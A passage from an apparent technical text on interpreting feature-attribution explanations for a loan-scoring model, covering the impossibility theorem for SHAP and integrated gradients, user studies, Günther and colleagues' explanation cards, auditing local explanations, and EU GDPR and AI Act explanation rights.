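The attribution for savings is negative for everyone with below-average savings, half of all applicants, even though saving more raises the score of anyone who has an income. Its sign shows only whether the applicant's savings are above or below average. The size of an attribution also doesn't show how much the score changes per unit of the feature. The refused applicant's income has an attribution of 0.15, while her score rises by 0.5 per unit of income.

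In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of how people interpret explanations, four participants took the sign and size of an attribution as evidence of which way to change the feature. Participants also misread counterfactuals, and seven assumed that the features in the smallest change were the most important for the original prediction. Four inferred a feature's effect from the direction of the change. One of them reasoned that if the smallest change raises a feature, that feature must have lowered the result. This reasoning fails for an applicant with an income of 0.8 and savings of 0.6. Her savings have a SHAP value of +0.065, but the smallest single-feature change that gets her the loan is an increase in savings to 0.625.

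A reader can do better by dividing the attribution by the feature's distance from its average. For a linear model, this gives the feature's exact weight, unless the value is exactly average. For the applicant with savings of 0.6, it gives 0.065/0.1 = 0.65. The true slope is 0.8, so the direction is right, and the estimate of the savings she would need is 0.631 instead of 0.625. The correction works here because the score rises in a straight line as savings grow.

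### No better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, asked whether any way of reading attributions is reliable for models in general. They treat the reader's question as a hypothesis test. Suppose the question is whether the refused applicant's score would rise if her income rose by 0.1. A test is any rule that turns the attributions into a yes or a no, possibly with some randomness. Two numbers describe its quality:

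sensitivity = the lowest probability of a yes, over all models for which yes is correct

specificity = the lowest probability of a no, over all models for which no is correct

A reader who ignores the attributions and answers yes with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p. These add up to 1. The theorem states that no test based on a complete and linear attribution method is guaranteed to do better:

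sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Integrated gradients and SHAP with marginal replacement are both complete and linear. (In the section on Shapley values, completeness went by the name of efficiency.)

The theorem also needs two assumptions. First, the baseline, which for SHAP is the whole population, must include values outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. If SHAP compared the applicant only with people whose incomes were within 0.1 of hers, her attribution would depend much more on how the model behaves nearby. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with a suitable piecewise linear shape outside it. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

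Two models that ignore savings are enough to show how the proof works. One is x1/2, from the first section. The other gives a score of 0 up to an income of 0.12. The score then rises linearly to 0.5 at an income of 0.7 and falls linearly to 0.2 at the highest income.

| | x1/2 | Peaked model |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's score | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average score | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| SHAP values (income, savings) | 0.15, 0 | 0.15, 0 |
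| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 0.40, 0 | 0.40, 0 |
| Score if her income rises to 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

Earning more helps her under x1/2 and hurts her under the peaked model, but the attributions are identical. Any test that uses only the attributions to decide whether earning more helps her must therefore return yes with the same probability p for both models. It is right with probability p for x1/2 and 1 − p for the peaked model, so its sensitivity and specificity cannot add up to more than 1.

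The same construction works for any two behaviours near the applicant. We choose the behaviour there, then adjust the model at other incomes until the average returns to the required value. For integrated gradients, only the score at the baseline has to match. Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to practical questions, such as whether a change would reverse a decision and whether a model relies on a spurious feature.

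Bilodeau and colleagues show that even for some simple polynomials, the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. For the lender's formula, also a polynomial, the attribution for savings has the wrong sign in half of all cases. Integrated gradients with the average applicant as the baseline give the same values as SHAP here, so they do no better.

### Why the gradient escapes

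The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. At an income of 0.8, the slope for income is 0.5 under x1/2 and −1 under the peaked model, so a reader could tell from the gradients which model's output increases with a small raise. In general, a nonzero slope by definition gives the direction of the response to an infinitesimal change.

The advantage disappears if the reader has a fixed change in mind and knows nothing about how fast the slope can vary. The ripple in the section on gradients could make the slope for income negative even where earning 0.1 more would have raised the score. If the class of models allows such ripples, two models in it can have the same gradient at the explained point but respond in opposite ways to a raise of 0.1, so a test based on the gradient has no general guarantee for a change of that size either.

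### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attribution methods on neural networks for five tabular and three image datasets. They plotted ROC curves, which show how sensitivity and specificity trade off as the reader moves the cutoff between yes and no. The curves for SHAP and integrated gradients often ran close to the diagonal that guessing would produce. They reported the results only as curves, without a single score for how well each method performed.

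Their alternative is to state the question precisely, then run the model on inputs chosen to answer it. The lender can learn whether savings of 0.625 would be enough by running its model once. To find the smallest sufficient amount, it could try 100 values between 0.5 and 1. Like a search for counterfactuals, this could miss a very narrow range of approvals, but each result is correct for the input tried.

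The number of queries needed rises steeply when many features can change together. In an example from Bilodeau and colleagues, about 20,000 queries are enough for a model with ten features, and this number grows exponentially with the number of features. Computing an attribution can also take more than 20,000 queries. In experiments by Hwang and colleagues, KernelSHAP combined 1,024 coalitions with 100 background rows, or about 100,000 model evaluations for one explanation.

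Some attributions directly give the model's response to a specific change. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024), a study of explanations in healthcare, compares SHAP with Occlusion-1, a form of occlusion that sets the feature to a chosen baseline value instead of zero. With the average savings of 0.5 as the baseline, the applicant with savings of 0.6 would get an Occlusion-1 value of 0.08 for savings, meaning that her score would be exactly 0.08 lower with savings of 0.5. Her SHAP value of 0.065 averages over two different comparisons, so she can't read it as the effect of one specific change. But Occlusion-1 covers only a change to the baseline, and the applicant wants to know about saving more.

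Direct querying also requires access to the model, which a loan applicant rarely has. The lender would have to answer her questions or offer a tool that does. Like counterfactuals, the answers describe how the model responds to changes in its inputs and leave out any side effects of earning or saving more.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem rules out only a worst-case guarantee. For every test, a rich class of models contains a pair that defeats the test, but the models that banks and hospitals train may not come in such pairs. For example, a bank might know that its score never falls as income rises. This would exclude the peaked model, but the bank would also know the direction of the response without any attribution.

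Attributions can be useful for smaller classes of models. For linear models, dividing a feature's attribution by its distance from the average predicts the response exactly. SHAP values are also informative for trees of limited depth, as the previous section explained, but only in the sense that they rule out some pattern of scores, which may have nothing to do with the change a reader is considering. Günther and colleagues also point to a 2024 result by Hill and others, who measured how the uncertainty of local explanations grows with the geometric complexity of the decision boundary. This suggests that attributions are more likely to be reliable for every input if the boundary is simple.

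According to an appendix to the preprint of the same title (2022), the theorem doesn't cover SHAP with conditional replacement. But conditional SHAP values can be nonzero for a feature that the model ignores, so this exception isn't a reason to use them for predicting responses.

### Can people predict the model?

The theorem doesn't show what readers learn from explanations of real models, so researchers test this by asking people to predict what a model will do. Two early experiments, from 2018 and 2020, led to different conclusions about anchors and LIME.

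Ribeiro and colleagues first simulated a reader who applied each LIME explanation to everyone in the test data, no matter how different they were from the person whose prediction it explained. This reader predicted the model's label correctly 65.7% to 81.0% of the time, depending on the dataset and model, which was well below the precision of anchors on the same data.

They then recruited 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. The students looked at ten of a model's predictions and tried to predict its output for ten new people. They repeated this after seeing one explanation, and again after seeing two. Each student used LIME for one dataset and anchors for the other. A similar task used a system that answers questions about pictures. The students were to predict only when very confident, and otherwise to choose "I don't know".

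The table gives the share of their predictions that were correct and, in brackets, the share of questions for which they made a prediction.

| Task | No explanation | One LIME explanation | One anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 54.8% (79.6%) | 68.3% (89.2%) | 100% (43.1%) |
| Repeat offending | 83.1% (63.5%) | 98.1% (55.4%) | 97.8% (24.6%) |
| First picture | 61.5% (39.8%) | 57.5% (71.5%) | 93.0% (31.9%) |
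| Second picture | 68.4% (30.8%) | 76.3% (54.2%) | 98.9% (27.3%) |

Students with anchors were nearly always right when they made a prediction, and they worked faster, taking 13 seconds per prediction on the census data compared with 28.5 for LIME. But they made far fewer predictions. Multiplying the percentage of questions students answered by the percentage of those answers that were right gives roughly the share of all questions they got right. On the census data this is 61% for LIME, 43% for anchors and 44% for no explanation, and LIME also beats anchors in the other three tasks. The main benefit of anchors was that students could recognise the cases an explanation didn't cover.

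The samples were small, and some results changed a lot after students saw a second explanation. On the repeat-offending data, the accuracy of students who used LIME fell from 98.1% to 72.9%. On the census data, it rose from 68.3% to 89.9%, slightly above the 87.4% for anchors.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested 32 undergraduates, some of them twice, and required them to answer every question. They analysed 2,166 responses about two neural networks, one for film reviews and one for census data. In half of the experiment, called forward simulation, students predicted the network's output for new inputs, studied explanations of other examples, and then predicted the same outputs again. In the other half, called counterfactual simulation, they predicted the network's output for an altered version of an input, before and after seeing an explanation for the original.

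The design prevented some easy ways to succeed. Students never had to predict the network's output on an input that had been explained, so an explanation could not give away the answer. The network was wrong in half of the cases, so knowing the true label didn't help. Half of the alterations changed the network's output.

Besides LIME and anchors, Hase and Bansal tested three methods. The prototype method shows a similar training example. The decision-boundary method shows a series of edits that leads to a different label. The composite method combines the other four. This table gives the change in students' accuracy after they saw explanations, in percentage points.

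| Method | Film reviews | Census data |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 |

Students initially averaged 62.7% accuracy on film reviews and 70.7% on census data. The margins of error ranged from about 9 to 13 points, so only LIME's gain on census data was statistically significant. When Hase and Bansal grouped the responses by type of test instead, the prototype method's gain of 9.5 points in counterfactual simulation was also significant. Two significant results out of 20 comparisons are weak evidence, because chance alone would produce one on average. But the margins are so wide that the experiment could easily have missed real benefits of five points or more.

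One failure shows why anchors did less well when people had to answer every question. The network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor was the word "bittersweet". The altered review began "A teary film", so the anchor no longer applied. These students had to guess, whereas students in the 2018 study could have answered "I don't know". Only 7 of the 13 responses they gave after seeing explanations from the various methods were correct.

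Students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the reasons for the network's output. These ratings didn't predict whether the students would answer correctly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. The composite explanations were among the best rated, though they didn't clearly improve accuracy. In the 2018 study, 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors. Both results are a reason not to judge an explanation method by how much people like it.

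### Confidence without accuracy

Later user studies have not settled whether explanations help. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed and notes that explanations can sometimes improve decisions and reduce overreliance on a model.

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, studied how explanations affect decisions. They compared eight versions of Shapley values that differ in how they fill in absent features. The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases from five datasets on fraud, credit, income and maternal health. For each case, they saw a model's risk score and, except in a control condition, a bar chart of the four largest attributions with a short written description. They then decided whether the case was a risk, and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

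The table shows odds ratios for six of the versions. The ratios for accuracy and confidence compare each version with no explanation, and a value of 1 means no difference. The ratios for clarity compare each version with the average explanation. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Absent features come from | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal replacement | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
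| Each feature's own distribution, separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52* |
| Conditional replacement | 0.99 | 1.58* | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual inputs | 1.02 | 1.55* | 1.25 |
| Average values | 1.05 | 1.49* | 1.17 |
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57* |

Conditional values raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58% but left accuracy unchanged, and none of the eight versions reliably improved it. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a serious risk of automation bias, in which people trust a system more than its performance justifies. Participants were also much less accurate when the model's score was further from the truth, as we would expect if they mostly followed the score regardless of the explanation.

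The accuracy figures are imprecise. For conditional values, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.68 to 1.44. If people were right 80% of the time without an explanation, they could be right anywhere from 73% to 85% of the time with one, so the study doesn't rule out a modest benefit or a modest harm.

The results for conditional values may also have suffered because the researchers estimated the attributions with neural networks, which they trained to produce explanations within milliseconds. For conditional values, the estimated top feature matched that of a slower, more exact calculation only 63% of the time, compared with 80% for marginal values. Participants who saw conditional values were more confident even though the explanations were often wrong about the most important feature.

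The study also tested whether common automatic measures of explanation quality, including deletion and insertion scores, predict how people respond. None was associated with greater clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated on a few features were associated with lower confidence, although designers often assume that shorter explanations are easier to understand.

These participants judged the cases themselves, whereas the students in the earlier studies predicted the model's response. A person could learn exactly how a model responds to a change and still make no better decisions about fraud, so the study is only indirect evidence about how well people understand the model's responses.

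### Language models as readers

Some recent studies use language models instead of human readers, which is much cheaper. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) gave SHAP values to two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and asked them whether a changed input would get a higher, lower or similar prediction. The models were right 53.3% of the time. The correct answer was "higher" in 28 of the 60 cases, so always giving that answer would have scored 46.7%. Adding a written explanation of the SHAP values raised accuracy to 57.9%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

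*Would this change your answer?* (2026) applied the same idea to language models that explain their own behaviour in words. Another model, the simulator, read a conversation, with or without the first model's explanation, and predicted how the first model's behaviour would change if the prompt were different. Across five simulators, the explanations did not improve predictions for either model studied, Qwen3-8B or Qwen3.5-397B. Training the two models to explain themselves helped weak simulators but made strong ones less accurate, because the new explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

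## Stating and checking how far an explanation holds

Readers make many of their mistakes by applying an explanation to changes it doesn't cover, and explanations rarely come with a stated range. A provider with access to the model can work out that range and report it. The refused applicant would then learn both how much to save and how far her income could fall before the advice stopped working.

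### Kinds of range

A gradient can come with a radius, the largest distance from the explained point within which the gradient changes by no more than a chosen tolerance. In the lender's formula the gradient changes by exactly the distance moved, so a tolerance of 0.1 gives a radius of 0.1. Within that radius, the linear prediction is off by at most 0.005. If the lender adds the ripple from the section on gradients, the radius drops below 0.0005, and the applicant would know from this not to plan with her gradient.

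Günther and colleagues define three properties for counterfactuals in their paper on explanation cards. Let xC be the counterfactual and t the threshold for the new label.

- Monotonicity: raising feature j further never reverses the new label, so f(xC + λ · ej) ≥ t for every λ ≥ 0, where ej is a step of 1 in feature j alone.
- Stability of the counterfactual: xC lies inside a box in which every input has the new label, so f(x) ≥ t throughout the box.
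- Stability around the input: x0 lies inside a box in which every input has the old label and would get the new one through the same change, so f(x) < t ≤ f(x + xC − x0) throughout the box.

Suppose the lender advises the applicant to raise her savings from 0.5 to 0.7, which would give her a score of 0.56.

| Property | What the lender can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity in savings | With an income of 0.8, any savings above 0.7 also get the loan |
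| Stability of the counterfactual | Everyone with an income above 0.75 and savings above 0.67 gets the loan |
| Stability around the input | Everyone with an income of 0.75 to 0.85 and savings of 0.47 to 0.58 gets a refusal now, and would get the loan by saving 0.2 more |

The smallest sufficient increase in her savings, to 0.625, is unstable because it puts her exactly on the threshold, where any drop in income would mean another refusal. With savings of 0.7, she would still get the loan if her income fell to 0.715. A lender therefore has to choose between asking for the smallest change and asking for a larger one that leaves her some room for error.

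For continuous models, either kind of stability makes a counterfactual informative, but monotonicity alone does not. A tiny box also counts as stable, so the provider needs to report the box's size.

### Finding the range in trees and networks

Günther and colleagues derive the boxes from a decision tree's branches. Each test on the way to a leaf limits one feature, and together the limits form a box in which everyone gets the same score. Suppose the lender uses a small tree that refuses everyone with savings up to 0.65 and approves the others if their income is above 0.78. The counterfactual (0.8, 0.7) is stable throughout its leaf, which covers incomes above 0.78 and savings above 0.65. For stability around the input, we shift this box down by 0.2 in savings, the recommended increase, and keep the part that overlaps the applicant's own leaf. This leaves incomes above 0.78 and savings between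 0.45 and 0.65.

Every point in a box taken from a single leaf gets the same label, but the box can be smaller than necessary because the leaf next to it may have that label too. To check monotonicity, the lender increases the feature and checks the prediction in every leaf it crosses. A gradient's radius is the distance from the explained point to the nearest edge of its leaf, although the gradient inside the leaf is always zero. With several hundred trees, the score is certain to be constant only in the overlap of the leaves that contain the point, one from each tree, and this region may be very small.

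A neural network built from ReLUs is linear as long as none of its units switches on or off. Until one does, each unit's input z has a constant gradient, so the unit cannot switch within a distance of |z|/‖∇z‖ from the explained point. The smallest such distance over all units is a radius within which the network's gradient doesn't change. For the small network that adds two inputs and caps the sum at 1, the radius around the point (1, 1) is 0.707. In a large network, some unit is likely to be close to switching, so the radius can be much smaller than the distance over which the gradient stays roughly the same.

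The provider can find a box in which a network keeps its label by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. If income lies between 0.8 and 0.9 and savings between 0.6 and 0.7, a unit that computes 2 · x1 − x2 returns a value between 0.9 and 1.2. Repeating this layer by layer gives a lower limit on the score for the whole box. If that limit is above the threshold, everyone in the box gets the loan. The same calculation for the slope can establish monotonicity if the slope's lower limit is not negative. But the ranges widen with every layer, because the calculation treats each unit as if it could take its most extreme value independently of the others. In a deep network, the provider may therefore be able to prove that the label holds in only a small part of the true box.

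### A card for a loan applicant

Günther and colleagues propose giving people this information on an explanation card, a short text in which the provider lists what the reader can and cannot conclude. The card is meant to shift responsibility for correct interpretation from the reader to the provider.

In one example, a 32-year-old has an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and suggests raising her balance to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year, so she will be 34 when she applies again. She is assuming that the advice will still work when she is two years older, but an ordinary counterfactual does not establish this.

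The paper's loan card explains a decision tree for credit data from southern Germany. The applicant has no savings, and the card advises her to open a savings account and put 100 Deutschmarks in it. It adds four statements about the range of this advice:

- Any savings above 100 marks will do, as long as she doesn't open a checking account.
- Her housing and other loans don't affect the decision.
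- Changes in other features, such as her job or the number of her dependants, may affect it.
- Similar applicants who are younger than 26.5, have no checking account and have savings below 100 marks get the same refusal and the same advice.

The first, second and fourth statements are guarantees, because they come from the tree itself, not from a sample of its outputs. A second card, for a tree that predicts income, shows how such a guarantee can expose odd behaviour. Its advice to one person is to get a master's degree and work 32 hours a week instead of 25. The advice also holds for longer hours, but only if the person's education does not exceed a master's degree. Someone who read the counterfactual without the card would probably assume that a doctorate was at least as good.

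The loan card gives an age limit only for similar applicants, so a 25-year-old who needs two years to save the money can't be sure that the advice will still apply to her. The guarantees also apply only to the tree the bank uses today. If the bank retrains it before she applies again, the boxes may move.

### A card for a doctor

SHAP values need a more technical card. In an example using heart disease data, Günther and colleagues imagine a doctor who wants to understand a model's prediction for a 43-year-old patient whose age has a SHAP value of −0.22. The doctor might assume that similar patients have similar values. A plot of SHAP values against age can test this, and here most patients of about that age have values between −0.3 and −0.1.

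Even if 53-year-olds have values around zero in the plot, the patient's predicted risk might not be higher if he were ten years older, and risk might not rise with age in general. For one patient in the paper, the plotted values rise with age among similar patients, but the model's prediction falls when only his age increases. Age can also change the SHAP values of his other features, such as chest pain during exercise, and the plot for age doesn't show those changes.

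The card therefore adds the model's actual response. The provider constructs it in four steps:

1. Find the 50 patients most similar to the explained one, and report the box of feature values that contains them.
2. Plot their SHAP values for one feature, with a curve fitted through them.
3. For each patient, vary this feature within the box while keeping the others fixed, and record how the prediction changes. Shift the resulting curve so that it passes through the patient's own SHAP value.
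4. Draw dotted lines along the highest and lowest of these curves.

Suppose that the lender draws the dotted lines for everyone in a box that includes the refused loan applicant, with incomes from 0.7 to 0.9 and savings from 0.4 to 0.6. At savings of 0.6, the lines are at 0.06 and 0.11. Her own curve starts at her SHAP value of zero and has to end between them, so raising her savings to 0.6 would increase her score by 0.06 to 0.11. The true increase is 0.08. But the card still doesn't show whether she would get the loan, because a score between 0.46 and 0.51 could mean a refusal or a loan.

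SHAP values can also guarantee a range for the score. They are locally stable if each feature j's SHAP value stays within εj of its value at the explained point throughout a region. Since the SHAP values add up to the score minus the average score, the score can then change by at most the sum of these tolerances. In the applicant's box, the SHAP values of her income (0.15) and savings (0) each change by at most 0.07. Everyone in the box must therefore score within 0.14 of her, between 0.26 and 0.54. The actual range is 0.28 to 0.54.

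Another theorem bounds how far the model is from additive within the region. It uses the variance of each feature's SHAP value among people who share the same value of that feature, averaged over the region. If this average is at most ε for all d features, some additive model matches the original with a mean squared error of at most d² · ε. For the applicant's box, ε is about 0.00008, so the typical error is at most 0.018. Reading effects off a SHAP plot is therefore nearly safe within the box, but not over the whole square.

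The region on the doctor's card covers men aged 29 to 62 with a resting blood pressure of 112 to 160, with further limits on cholesterol and several other measurements. The dotted lines are close together, so the plot roughly shows how age affects the prediction. For another patient, the card for the same model shows lines so far apart that the plot is useless.

The card's guarantee is weaker than the loan card's. The dotted lines cover the patients in the plot, while local stability requires a limit for every possible patient in the box. A patient with an unusual combination of values could be inside the box but outside the lines.

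Günther and colleagues leave testing the two cards on people to future work. They cite a 2024 experiment by VanNostrand and others as evidence that people understand counterfactuals better when these are presented as regions, but that experiment predates the cards. Since some earlier explanations made people more confident without making them more accurate, a useful test would ask applicants and doctors to predict the model's response with and without a card.

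### Checking explanations from the outside

A card helps only if its statements are true. A provider that controls both the model and the explanations could give misleading explanations, so an outsider may want to check them. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) examines how much data this check requires when the auditor sees only what customers see. The auditor might be a consumer group that collects the data, decisions and explanations of many applicants but cannot run the model.

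They define a local explanation at x as a pair (Rx, gx), where Rx is a region around x and gx is a simple model that should match the original inside it. For an anchor, the region is the box and the simple model gives everyone in it the same label. For a gradient, the region is a small ball and the simple model is linear. SHAP values don't fit the definition, because it isn't clear which region or simple model they correspond to. Three quantities describe the explanations:

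local loss at x = the share of people in Rx for whom gx gives the wrong label

local mass at x = the share of all people who are in Rx

locality λ = the smallest local mass at any x

The anchor "income at most 0.8" has a local loss of 0.081 and a local mass of 0.8. The auditor picks a limit γ on acceptable local loss and tries to estimate the share of people whose explanations reach or exceed that limit. The estimate may be slightly off, with a relative tolerance of ε1 in γ and a tolerance of ε2 in the share.

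The lower bound is a worst-case result. For almost any data distribution and any auditor, there are a model and a set of anchor-like explanations with locality λ for which the auditor's estimate is wrong at least a third of the time, if the number of people n in the sample satisfies

n ≤ c0 / (ε · λ^(1 − c1 · ε)), where ε is the larger of ε1 and ε2

Here c0 and c1 are constants. When ε is small, the data required grow almost in proportion to 1/λ, because the auditor can judge an explanation only from people who happen to fall inside its region. Pooling weak evidence from many regions doesn't avoid this limit, because the proof constructs models for which data from a handful of people per region reveal nothing.

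There is also an upper bound. An auditor can split the sample in two and use the second half to test the explanations given to the first. Apart from logarithmic factors, this takes a number of people on the order of

1/ε2² + 1/(λ · γ² · ε1²)

The two bounds together show that the size of the regions largely determines whether an audit is feasible.

Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant that nobody within 0.101 of her gets the loan. The ball of that radius around her contains 3.2% of applicants, and one approved person inside it would disprove the claim. To show with 95% confidence that at most 5% of the people in the ball are exceptions, the auditor needs to sample 59 of them and find that all were refused. The calculation is the same as for anchors. Finding 59 people in the ball takes a sample of about 1,800 applicants, which a consumer group might manage.

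With ten independent features, a box that covers a fifth of each feature's scale contains 0.2¹⁰ of all applicants, or about one in ten million. The auditor would need about 580 million applicants to find 59 people inside it. A region can therefore be wide in every feature and still contain too few applicants to check.

Choosing larger regions doesn't always help. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which the data lie on three concentric spheres and the middle one has a different label from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation within a ball either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers at most 3^(1 − d) of the data, where d is the number of dimensions. With ten dimensions, that is about one data point in 20,000.

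Locality is defined by the smallest region, which often makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. The lender's claims of the form "nobody within this distance gets the loan" have a locality of zero, because the distance can be arbitrarily small for applicants just below the threshold. An auditor could still check the claims made to everyone else. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also accept that anchors for tables with few features can be auditable. Passing the audit would still not establish trust, because an explanation can match the model in its region and mislead in other ways.

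They conclude that an auditor needs more access to the model. With permission to run it, the auditor in the ten-feature example could generate 59 random applicants inside the box and get the same evidence as from 580 million real ones. If the model is a decision tree and the auditor can inspect it, the auditor could read off the leaf instead of sampling.

### What European law requires

European Union law gives people two overlapping rights to an explanation. The older one, in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. That person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

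The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her as too great a risk. The credit agency told her only that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the information it sent suggested her credit was very good.

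The court in Vienna that referred the case had appointed an expert, who listed what the agency should disclose. The list included the formula, the value the agency gave her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. These intervals resemble the boxes on an explanation card. The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

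The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. It ruled that she has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The Vienna court could, however, accept an explanation that tells her to what extent different data would have led to a different result. A counterfactual gives one example of a change in the data that would have done so. A stability region comes closer to the Court's wording because it shows how far the data can vary before the result changes.

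The newer right, in Article 86 of the EU AI Act, entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements (official text, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). It applies to most of the high-risk systems listed in an annex to the Act, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk, as the leasing industry association Leaseurope notes. The organisation that uses the system must provide the explanation, so a bank can't refer the applicant to its software supplier. Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of the system's output. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already grant the same right.

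Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* has applied since 2 August 2026, the general starting date set in Article 113. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept that date but postponed other parts of the Act, including the rules that classify the listed systems as high-risk, which now apply from 2 December 2027. Until then, it is doubtful whether anyone can use the right in practice. Even after that date, the Act will generally cover high-risk systems already in service only if their design changes significantly. A lender that keeps its old model may therefore owe explanations only under the GDPR.

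### Contesting a decision

Under the GDPR, people can express their view of an automated decision and contest it. According to the Court of Justice, they need an explanation because they can't do this effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision.

The European consumer organisation BEUC argues that this purpose should also determine what Article 86 requires. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), it says the explanation should help people recognise possible breaches of the law, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight, and then complain to a supervisory authority. It asks for official guidelines that would encourage companies to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and warns that the right could otherwise become "a purely formal obligation".

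No local explanation can satisfy this demand by itself. Gradients, Shapley values, anchors and counterfactuals describe how the model's output depends on its inputs, not whether an employee reviewed the case or anyone validated the training data. BEUC's paper is a policy statement and contains no evidence on how often explanations lead to successful complaints.

Günther and colleagues claim less for their cards. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to give the organisations that use them enough information to interpret the output. A software company could supply cards for this purpose, and the bank could use them to write its explanation for the applicant. Whether this would satisfy the law depends partly on technical standards that European standards bodies are still developing.

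Like an ordinary counterfactual, a card can help the refused applicant challenge an error in her data. The stability box also shows that if her savings were really 0.72, a small dispute about her exact income wouldn't affect the outcome. If her data are correct, the card helps her less. It shows what would change the decision, but not whether a threshold of 0.5 is justified or whether the lender's model treats some groups unfairly.

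She also has to trust the size of the box stated on the card. The ruling in C-203/22 offers a way to check such statements without making the model public. If a company says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the protected information to the supervisory authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. National law may not impose a blanket ban on access in such cases, according to the Court of Justice's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). An authority that received the lender's tree could check the applicant's box in a single step, while a consumer group with only the decisions and explanations might need them for millions of applicants.
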